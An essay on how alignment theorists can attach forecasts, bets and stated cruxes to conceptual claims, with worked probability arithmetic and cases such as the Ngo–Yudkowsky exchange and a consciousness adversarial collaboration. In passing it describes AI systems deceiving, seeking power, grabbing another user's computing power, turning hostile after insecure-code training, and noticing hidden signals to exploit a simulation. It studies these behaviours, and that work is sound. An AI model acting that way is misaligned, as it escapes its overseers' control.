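# Attaching forecasts, bets and stated cruxes to conceptual claims about AI alignment

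## Why theorists are asked to commit themselves in advance

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend, including systems far more capable than any that exist today. Much of the field is experimental, with researchers training models and measuring what they do. Another part consists of arguments about machines that nobody can yet examine, and theorists can disagree about these for years because no experiment they can run would settle the matter. One proposed remedy is to have theorists commit themselves in advance, by making public statements that later evidence can count against. A theorist might put a probability on some near-term event, bet money on it against a colleague who disagrees, or name the finding that would change their mind.

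### Claims that rest on argument

adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, split the field in two. Applied research runs experiments and adapts existing machine learning. Conceptual research tries to clear up confused ideas, such as deception or power-seeking by AI systems, and looks for solutions to the problems that this thinking turns up.

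In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods such as proof give much help in evaluating it at the time it has to be evaluated. Evaluators must then rely mostly on thinking and argument. The definition concerns how work can be evaluated, not the skill that went into it, so Einstein's relativity falls outside it. Relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but physicists could check both its mathematics and its predictions. Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where he finds humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker than in the sciences.

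A conceptual alignment claim is a claim about how advanced AI will behave, or about how to make it safe, that rests mainly on argument. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave an early version of one such claim, that capable AI will tend to seek power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system that is good at reaching goals has a reason to seek these things whatever its goal is. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out another in 2019, that training may produce goals nobody intended. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same rewarded behaviour. The difference between them would show only later, when circumstances change.

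Experimenters can now study both ideas in existing models, and Carlsmith notes that deception in particular has become easier to test as models have improved. But the claims are about systems more capable than those in the laboratory. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that there is no direct test because nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from these about the system they care about.

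Other fields have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. They lost some decades to the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this kind of repair, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. They focus on research done by AI agents, but say human researchers face the same difficulty. A reader in the forum discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that scientists with good judgement can keep gathering evidence until the doubters give in, which is why bad ideas can die out in science but persist in philosophy. Carlsmith is a little less pessimistic,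 granting that thinking alone gives some signal, though he still regards it as a weak way to evaluate research.

### What people remember having expected

When no one can run the deciding experiment, theorists can still explain the results that come in, but a result is easy to explain once it is known.

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write insecure code, and that the model then gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Before releasing the paper, the team had asked other researchers to judge how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising overall, according to a thread by Evans reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment*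 (2025). After the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected this all along. According to the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*, most of them were misdescribing what they had expected.

That is probably right, but the survey can't prove it about any particular person. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, and the people who answered it may not be the people who posted. A registered forecast would have settled the question for any one of those who posted. Such a forecast gives a probability for a defined event and is written down and dated before the outcome is known. Evans also said that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted the result.

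A longer dispute arose over an old theory for which nobody had registered predictions. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) examined past writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that alignment is very hard. Barnett claimed that they had expected it to be difficult to specify human values in a form that people could consult and check. He argued that GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, so MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of, and that the hard part was getting the right preferences into the machine. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise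 and that his post had said so.

Much of this dispute was about how to read a fable in one of Yudkowsky's essays, in which a wish-granting device, asked to get your mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. Barnett thought the moral was that it is hard to state what you want. Yudkowsky thought it was about how much has to go into a machine's preferences, a different problem that GPT-4 may do nothing to solve. The texts partly support both readings. MIRI's Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language ability so early. But no one had written down, in 2010 or 2016, how the abilities of a system like GPT-4 would differ depending on whether MIRI's view was right, so the participants were left arguing about what the texts meant.

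Theorists who commit themselves in advance can't fit their theory to the result. A vague theory also becomes easier to spot, because its author has to say what it rules out and may find that it rules out nothing. Karl Popper complained that defenders of Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis could explain any conceivable event with them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of arguments for AI catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Richard Ngo once pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions from utility theory, the mathematics of consistent choice.

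### Does the date matter in itself?

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers of science have argued over whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it, which means being built to fit a result already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the history. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, that this reason is what supports the hypothesis, and that a mere guess gains no support from being made early. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation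 revisited*, likewise denies that the order of theory and evidence affects how well the evidence confirms the theory. Many philosophers now accept a weaker thesis, that a successful prediction matters as a sign that the theorist didn't fudge the theory or fit it to noise in the data, as theorists who already know the answer are tempted to do.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended the importance of prediction. In his best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no visible pattern, recites them back, and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also with heads for toss 100, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more, and they have good reason to. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about one in 6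 × 10^29, so it is far more likely that this person has some reliable method. Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In that version the second person's advantage nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and it no longer matters much who saw it first.

Lange's version is useful for deciding when to ask for a forecast. If readers can judge for themselves how coherent a theory is, the date of a prediction adds little. But arguments about advanced AI are long and informal, and experts who have read the same ones reach opposite conclusions. Readers therefore have to rely partly on the theorist's judgement, and a correct prediction is evidence about that judgement.

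### The arithmetic

The word for how strongly someone believes a claim is credence: the probability that the person gives to it. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. When an observation comes in, the rule for revising the odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is under one claim than under its rival.

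Suppose a reader assigns a 20% probability to the claim that training often produces unintended goals, and 80% to a rival claim that it rarely does. An experiment will test whether a model pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar setting. Defenders of the first claim put the chance that it will at 60%, defenders of the rival put it at 20%, and the reader accepts both figures. If the model pursues an unintended goal, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, which raises the reader's odds on the first claim from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 43%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/80 = 1/2, which lowers the odds to 1:8, a credence of about 11%.

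If the rival theory's defenders also say 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 20% whatever happens. The result then does nothing to decide between the theories, though the experiment may be ingenious, the transcript may be alarming, and both theories may "explain" it well.

The formula doesn't depend on when the 60% was written down, so Keynes's point stands. The date matters because readers have to get the 60% from the theorist. Suppose a theorist says nothing until the experiment is over. If the unintended goal appears, they recall having thought it 60% likely. If it doesn't, they recall having thought its absence 80% likely. These probabilities add up to 140%, but nobody notices because the theorist only ever reports one of them. Writing the forecast down first makes the two probabilities add up to 100%. It also penalizes vagueness. If the event occurs, a theorist who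 could say no better than 50% loses ground to a rival who said 90%, by a ratio of 1.8, even though the event was compatible with both theories.

The same arithmetic limits how much people can expect to change their minds. In the example, the reader should give the unintended goal a 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28% chance of appearing. The average of the two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities (28% for a credence of 43%, 72% for a credence of 11%), is 20%, which is the reader's starting credence. Carlsmith points out that you should therefore never think it more than 50% likely that your credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

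### Forecasts, bets and cruxes

A forecast gives a probability for a defined event. Making one takes work, because "models will have unintended goals" isn't yet a defined event, and someone has to write the rules that decide whether it happened. The forecaster also loses some reputation if the forecast goes wrong. The reader gets an exact number, but the event may have no bearing on the larger claim. If every rival theory gives the event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even an accurate forecast doesn't favour the theorist's claim over its rivals.

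A bet adds a stake and an opponent. Each bettor risks money and must agree on terms with someone who sees the world differently, which is often the greater difficulty. Someone who risks $100 to win $50 on an event should do so only if they think it at least 100/150, or 67%, likely, and the person on the other side should think it at most that likely. The reader therefore learns only a limit on each person's credence. The reader also learns that the two people expect different things, which long arguments often fail to establish. In a footnote to his post, Barnett says that he may be interested in betting against anyone who doubts that AI systems will soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as humans. This shows that he was confident, but he names no event, date or stake that would let a reader estimate how confident.

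A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. An author can state one without betting money or giving a probability, but if that answer comes in, they must either revise their view or explain in public why they won't. Vojta Kovarik stated one in the discussion under Barnett's post. He held that the problem had always been to get powerful AI to care about human preferences *robustly*, and said it would shift his view if developers could make language models impossible to "jailbreak" (to trick into breaking their own rules) without extra filters on inputs or outputs. Readers can learn from a crux like this how a near-term finding connects to the claim about advanced AI, which a forecast or a bet can leave out.

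Kovarik didn't say how far he would move, or how likely he thought the finding was. These two numbers constrain each other, so a theorist who states the first also sets an upper limit on the second, even without meaning to make a forecast. If someone gives a claim 1% and says that a certain discovery would bring them to 10%, then by Carlsmith's rule they can't think the discovery more than 10% likely. A higher chance of ending up at 10% would mean that their credence should already be above 1%.

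## Deriving a checkable consequence from a conceptual claim

Someone who believes that training often gives AI systems unintended goals has to add premises about the model, its training and the test before they can put a number, such as 60%, on the probability of a particular experimental result. These premises are called auxiliary assumptions, and they cause much of the difficulty of testing a conceptual claim.

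Even when a claim seems to have no checkable consequences, the intuitions behind it can sometimes yield predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, drew three from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him answer in Chinese as well as a native speaker without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. He also allowed that such a program might behave exactly like a person, so the argument itself rules out no behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues therefore based their predictions on the intuitions behind it. The first was that philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI. The second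 was that the symbol-based AI of Searle's day would not succeed. The third was that a project that used brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied the mind's functions, other things being equal. They counted the first two as correct, because AI researchers had moved away from symbolic programs, and in 2014 they thought it too early to judge the third.

These are real predictions, but they are only loosely connected to Searle's argument. Hubert Dreyfus predicted in 1965, for different reasons, that optimism about AI would fade, so the decline of symbolic programs hardly favours Searle's reasons over his. Language models now hold fluent conversations on ordinary computer chips, so the third prediction seems to have failed, unless artificial neural networks count as brain-like. Searle could accept that failure and still keep the Chinese Room argument, because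 the prediction also depends on the premise that understanding is hard to fake. Armstrong and colleagues admit that an author may reject the predictions others extract, and they warn against exaggerating an opponent's conclusion to make it easy to refute.

### Working through an example

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. A superintelligent chess computer built only to play well would have reason to improve itself, restate its goal as a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome), protect itself and that function, and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues split his thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true but thought the strong one needed more assumptions.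 One clear case is enough to establish the weak claim, and no number of systems without the drives refutes it. Anyone who makes the strong claim has to expect the drives in most systems, and has to say whether an existing model is capable enough for the claim to cover it.

The strong claim then needs a rival, which might be that AI systems seek extra resources only where their training rewarded them for it.

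The next step is to identify the claim's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues found several that Omohundro's paper doesn't defend, partly by treating humans as a possible counterexample. Some philosophers hold that an AI could have any motivation a human can have, and many people reject high-powered careers and don't try to become more rational. A defender of the strong claim must assume that typical AIs will differ from these people, or that the same people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

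Omohundro also expected an AI to come to maximize expected utility, which means choosing the action with the highest total value when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. He relied on a theorem that agents who don't choose this way can be exploited. But humans don't choose this way, and they mostly lose only small sums, to things like extended warranties. An AI might accept such losses rather than risk ceasing to care about something it values. So anyone defending Omohundro's prediction has to assume that the gains from maximizing outweigh the dangers. They must also assume that realistic AI systems have enough in common for general claims about them to hold, and that these systems' drives will be strong enough to make them sacrifice everything else.

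A researcher with this list can look for an observation on which the two views differ. Suppose a model has a long programming task and could finish sooner by taking another user's computing power, which its training never rewarded. Defenders of the strong claim should expect it to do this fairly often, and defenders of the rival should expect it to hardly ever do so. Before anyone runs the experiment, the two sides should agree on what a negative result would mean. If the model doesn't take the computing power, defenders of the strong claim can answer that it was too weak to notice the opportunity. To test this, the researcher can ask the model, in a separate run, to list every way of finishing sooner. If the model lists this option but still never takes it, the defenders can no longer give that answer and must give up a different assumption or part of the claim.

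### Why theorists can always explain away a failure

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experimenters never test a physical hypothesis on its own. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to beliefs in general, and it now goes by the name of the Duhem–Quine problem. Suppose a theory T implies an observation O only together with assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ:

(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

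If O doesn't appear, at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Logic alone can't determine which, so a theorist can always keep T and drop an assumption.

How much a failed prediction counts against a theory depends on how likely its auxiliary assumptions are. Suppose an unintended goal is certain to appear in an experiment if both the theory and one independent auxiliary assumption are true, and otherwise appears 20% of the time. If the assumption is 50% likely, the theory's defenders should expect the goal to appear with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. As in the earlier example, which used the same figure, the goal's failure to appear would lower the reader's probability for the theory only from 20% to 11%. If the assumption is 90% likely, the defenders' figure rises to 92%, and the same failure lowers the reader's probability from 20% to about 2%. Uncertainty also builds up quickly,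 since four independent assumptions that are each 84% likely are all true only about half the time. Theorists who want to put their theory at real risk should therefore rely on few assumptions and check those separately where they can.

Blaming an assumption is often right. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, worked out where another would have to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, later tried the same with Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory. Both excuses were good because each gave astronomers something specific to look for next.

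### What does expected utility theory predict?

In an online conversation in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory needs successful predictions at all. Yudkowsky relies on the theory when he argues that alignment will probably fail. He thinks an AI able to solve many new problems will weigh possible futures by how much it wants them and how likely they are, as people do.

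Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because human brains that evolved for life on the savanna later got people to the Moon. He said this was possible because the coherence in the brain is simple, even though the brain is large, and simple patterns can carry over to very different circumstances.

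When Ngo said he was asking for predictions rather than evidence in general, Yudkowsky replied that there tend to be few, because people have already predicted the same things on shallower grounds. His example was evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy orgasms. He said sceptics dismiss this as common sense, forgetting that if evolution hadn't shaped our minds, organisms might as well have wanted to roll down hills. Pressed again, he offered one advance prediction about AI. A large network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible paths to them, and will use roughly the product of the two to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

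Ngo found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can check yet while offering no new insight into things people can check. Yudkowsky said the claims were of the same kind in both cases, and gave the example that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that any theory can fit what people already know. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only if someone derives the theory's consequences wrongly, but Ngo said they were disagreeing about whether Yudkowsky himself had derived them correctly. People have often overrated elegant theories that matched the known data, and Ngo thought that falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this.

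Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory, but how much Apollo supports his depends on how probable it was under a rival view, and his case is weaker there. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo attributed the sudden rise of humans partly to a sharp cultural shift that won't occur when developers train AI. If Ngo is right, creatures that evolved on the savanna could still reach the Moon, so Apollo does little to decide between the two views.

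The advance prediction has a different weakness. No outward behaviour counts against it unless Yudkowsky limits what the AI might value, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, any sequence of decisions maximizes some sufficiently complicated utility function. Researchers could look for the weights inside the network, but he didn't say what they should find there, or how often the prediction could fail before he would give it up.

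Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had discussed his 2008 argument, made against the economist Robin Hanson, that AI could become far more capable by improving itself. Developers then reached powerful AI in a duller way, by training networks on many more chips. Yudkowsky called his old reasoning a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. Ngo answered that it was an incorrect argument, because it relied on the hidden premise that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and added that one should learn to say such premises out loud.

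In the later conversation, the two also tried to find a test whose result they would disagree about. Yudkowsky suspected that AI systems without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than even unintelligent humans. Ngo thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might already talk about abstract science as well as a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. He proposed giving such people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is and whether printing money raises it. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and suggested having the people read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and write their own. He also thought that rearranging other people's sentences had almost nothing to do with science. Ngo then pointed out that Yudkowsky wouldn't count even well-reviewed papers by a narrow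 AI as evidence, because he trusted reviewers so little.

Yudkowsky and his opponent stopped without agreeing on a test. Later models are far more capable than GPT-3, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky could say they have more general intelligence, and the two never agreed on how to measure it. Researchers did later register predictions about shard theory, a different theory of how training shapes an AI's values.

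### A prediction about bacteria

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a new prediction in the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, but doing both at once would waste energy, so Wentworth expected it to suppress one of the two reactions. He used utility theory to extend this to any number of reactions, predicting that at any given time, one can assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more in total than its outputs.

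Algebra shows how the prediction could fail. Let v_A and v_B be the values of two substances, and suppose that turning A into B uses energy worth e, while turning B back into A needs none. The cell should run the first reaction only if v_B ≥ v_A + e, and the second only if v_A ≥ v_B. Adding the two inequalities gives e ≤ 0, so a cell for which energy has any value shouldn't run both. In a real cell, hundreds of active reactions would each contribute an inequality. The prediction is false if no set of values satisfies them all.

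That version involves no uncertainty about the future, so it tests only the "utility" part of expected utility. Wentworth sketched a second prediction for organisms that store resources such as fat. The value of each stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism may face, with the same weights for every resource.

He expected some exceptions. Networks that carry signals inside a cell, for instance, burn energy to respond quickly, and his simple model gives no value to information. If a cell's metabolism breaks the rule, he predicted, biologists who investigate will probably find that the cell is spending the energy on something useful that they hadn't understood. If they look and find nothing, that is "a very big strike" against the theory.

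Adam Shimi, who had divided alignment research into conceptual and applied work, objected that this sounded like a way of keeping the theory whatever happened. He wanted to know which parts of it could be shown to be false. He gave the example of barrier results in computer science, which show that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP, and so save people from trying them. If Yudkowsky and Wentworth could see at a glance that an alignment proposal would fail, he wanted them to spell out the models they were using so that others could test those models. Wentworth answered that the fallback was itself falsifiable. He said that predictions often fail because some assumption that isn't central to the theory is false, and that one should then be able to find the false assumption. Shimi liked this way of putting it.

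Wentworth's answer is a good one. Like the prediction of Neptune, it is more than an empty excuse, because he named the assumption he would blame and told biologists where to look. But he set no limit on the search, and an imaginative biologist can nearly always think of some use for a puzzling reaction. Biochemists already know that some cells run opposing reactions at the same time, called futile cycles, and have suggested that some of these cycles produce heat or allow a faster response. The test would be stricter if Wentworth said in advance which uses count, how biologists should confirm them, and how many unexplained cases would be too many.

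Even a complete success would give little support to Yudkowsky's conclusions about AI. Evolution selects against waste, so a biologist who had never heard of utility theory would also expect bacteria to avoid waste. Someone can also accept that billions of years of selection produce efficient cells and still doubt that a few months of training produce an AI with consistent goals.

### Support from a derivation

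Others in that discussion thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of support. One pointed out that if someone shows you an engine that seems more efficient than thermodynamics allows, you should suspect a hidden source of energy before you doubt thermodynamics. Another said that some theories follow from more basic ones, as the conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics by Noether's theorem. Once you understand the derivation, you can't coherently imagine the same laws without the conclusion. A lack of advance predictions then needn't trouble you, and a critic has to find a fault in a premise or a step of the derivation.

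This is a fair account of thermodynamics, but physicists have also checked its premises very thoroughly. For expected utility theory, the theorem shows that an agent whose choices break certain rules can be exploited. Armstrong and colleagues' doubts about Omohundro all concern a separate question, whether training will produce agents that obey those rules. Shimi similarly pointed out that nobody can refute addition, but it is the wrong tool for operations where order matters. Ngo added that people who accepted a deep theory of AI without strong evidence that it applied would have to accept many others, including theories that tie AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic.

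The derivation does show what to test. Researchers can measure whether AI systems make fewer exploitable choices as they become more capable. If the systems don't, that wouldn't refute the theorem, but there would be less reason to apply it to AI.

### Turning questions into quantities

Arguments about AI risk often establish that something could happen but not how often it would. A researcher in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment research, spent two weeks turning vague questions into what the write-up calls quantitative cruxes. One vague question was how easily training produces a deceptive agent. The researcher first asked how small a neural network could be and still do everything on a list of hard tasks. It would have to pass an hour-long Turing test against a hostile questioner, reach a chess rating of 2400, put a satellite into orbit starting with $100 and an internet connection,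 publish original work in physics, mathematics and machine learning, and forecast next week's stock prices better than any human organization. The researcher then asked how much larger the network would have to be for ordinary training to find such a solution.

Each question was supposed to be one that some experiment could settle, at least in an ideal world. For the smallest network, researchers would have to run ever longer programs until they found a dangerous one, which is impossible in practice and would be dangerous if it weren't. The split is still useful, because two people who disagree about deception may agree about which programs could do the tasks and disagree only about which ones training would find. Researchers can also study the second question on a small scale, by taking a task whose shortest solution they know and measuring how much larger the network must be for training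 to succeed. To apply the answer to advanced AI, they have to assume that nothing changes abruptly as networks grow. They also need a separate argument that a system with these abilities would deceive, since it could do everything on the list honestly.

Some questions were hard to turn into checkable claims. The researcher wanted to know how much information about the outside world an AI in a simulation would need before it began to exploit its real situation. Counting bits didn't work, because the same message can be easy to notice in one form and hard to notice in another. You would soon notice a message written on your screen every day, but you might miss the same message if someone encoded it by making everything you see 1% brighter or darker.

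### An agreed test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have gone much further than alignment researchers in agreeing on tests with their opponents. In the Cogitate Consortium, supporters of two theories of consciousness worked with researchers who favoured neither. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a sudden burst of activity (ignition) broadcasts it across a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the cortex.

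*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for testing that theory against integrated information theory. Leading supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions. The plan sorted possible results in advance into successes, failures, and negative results that might only reflect the limits of the methods. It also labelled one prediction of integrated information theory, about where in the brain consciousness arises, as "auxiliary".

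The results appeared two years later in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The study included 256 people: 120 were scanned with functional MRI, 102 were scanned with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, they used a third of the data to tune the analysis and the rest for the test.

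| Prediction | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries what a person sees | Prefrontal activity revealed the category of a picture, but at best weakly which way a face was turned | Activity at the back of the cortex revealed both |
| What happens while the picture stays in view | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, enough to pass |
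| Which areas synchronize | The agreed measure found no support; a later, exploratory one did | The predicted lasting synchrony didn't appear |

The most serious failure for the workspace theory was the missing burst at the end. Weak instruments probably don't explain it, because the electrodes had recorded strong prefrontal responses when the same pictures appeared, and the predicted double burst did appear in the analysis of other parts of the brain. The worst result for integrated information theory was the missing synchrony. Its supporters can more plausibly attribute that result to limited data, since only 12 of the electrodes in that analysis were in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

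The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results backed their general claim that the rear of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, but conceded that the results did not support the synchrony prediction. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. They could blame the assumption that participants noticed the picture disappear, because the 2023 plan predicted a burst at that point only "if this offset is consciously detected". But Ferrante and colleagues thought that participants' experience had plainly changed when a blank screen replaced the picture.

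Neither side had to give up its central idea. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that each theory's mathematical or computational core is difficult to test directly, so they tested proposals about how the brain implements it. Supporters could revise those proposals and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) reports the usual complaint that the theories are "too well defended by auxiliary assumptions", though it puts more weight on problems with the measurements. Because they had committed to a prediction, workspace theorists still have to explain how a person becomes aware that a picture has gone when the predicted burst is absent. A second collaboration will test both theories in other primates and in mice, following *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

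The consortium could at least examine the kind of brain that both theories are about. Alignment researchers running a similar test on current models would also have to assume that these models resemble the advanced systems in dispute, and the two sides may well disagree about that.

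## Stating what would change your mind, and measuring by how much

Two people who can't agree on a test can still each say what would change their own mind, as Kovarik did about language models that nobody could jailbreak. If they also say how likely that event is and how much it would change their view, other people can check the crux.

Take the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and call it U. Call the nearer event that bears on it C. A complete crux contains four probabilities: the author's present credence in U, the chance of C by some date, the credence in U if C happens, and the credence in U if the date passes without it. The author can choose only three of them, because a rule of probability fixes the fourth:

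P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C)

Here P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens, and ¬C means that C doesn't happen.

Suppose you are at 20% on U, think C is 30% likely, and would go to 40% if it happened. The worlds in which C happens contribute 0.3 × 40% = 12 points to your present 20%. The other 8 must come from the 70% of worlds in which C doesn't happen, so your credence there must fall to 8/0.7, or about 11.4%. If you would stay at 20% in those worlds, your average future credence is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%, and you should be at 26% already. If you think C is 60% likely, the worlds in which it happens would contribute 24 points, which is already more than 20, so you would have to change one of your other numbers.

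People who say that some alarming event would worry them often don't say how much less worried they will be if it doesn't happen. Once they have given the first three numbers, anyone can calculate this.

### Changing your mind before the evidence arrives

Few people would break this rule in a simple example, but Carlsmith thinks many people break it when reasoning about AI, and that he did too. In 2021 he published a report that gave a 5% chance of misaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, which means killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. He also gave a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. If the danger comes only from such systems, his estimates imply about an 8% chance (5/65) of catastrophe if they are developed.

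Carlsmith realized that he expected to feel very frightened, not 92% confident of survival, when he faced machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion. Since he already thought such machines were more likely than not to be built, he had no reason to wait for them before raising his estimate of the risk, and he soon more than doubled it.

He thinks people make this mistake because future events feel abstract. For example, someone might be 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart", and expect to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if you ask them before they have seen such a model, they may well answer 10%.

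You can still know which way you will probably move. If you are 99% sure that a candidate won an election, there is a 99% chance that tomorrow's newspaper will make you slightly more confident and a 1% chance that your confidence will drop to zero. Carlsmith also describes a boat on a river, an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You start with an 8% chance of dying, and you are 80% sure that you will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AI risk is small can likewise expect to worry a little more as AI advances, but they can't expect to jump from 8% to 50%.

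*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster who caught this mistake during a study. The forecaster had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at one in 100 million. On a call, they guessed there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. When they saw what this implied, they raised the forecast tenfold. They were right to raise it, but they had to guess by how much, because they hadn't said how high their forecast might go. They made their final revision, to one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

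Carlsmith warns that numbers this small can change enormously without new evidence. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. He also allows an exception to the whole argument, for cases where you don't trust your future judgement. If you are afraid of flying, you know that your estimate of a crash will shoot up once you board, but you shouldn't raise it now. So a crux should name something that *ought* to change your mind, which may differ from what will. If your old number was simply wrong, he thinks you should say "oops" and change it, even if your past self would have called that change nearly impossible.

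### A prize for changing a funder's mind

Kovarik named a finding and gave no numbers. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money made from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published numbers without naming a finding. It stated its credences about AI and offered large prizes for arguments that changed them. It gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI (AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work) and go extinct or lose most of its potential, assuming someone developed AGI by 2070. Anyone who moved the fund below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. The fund also gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043, and would pay for a move below 10% or above 45%.

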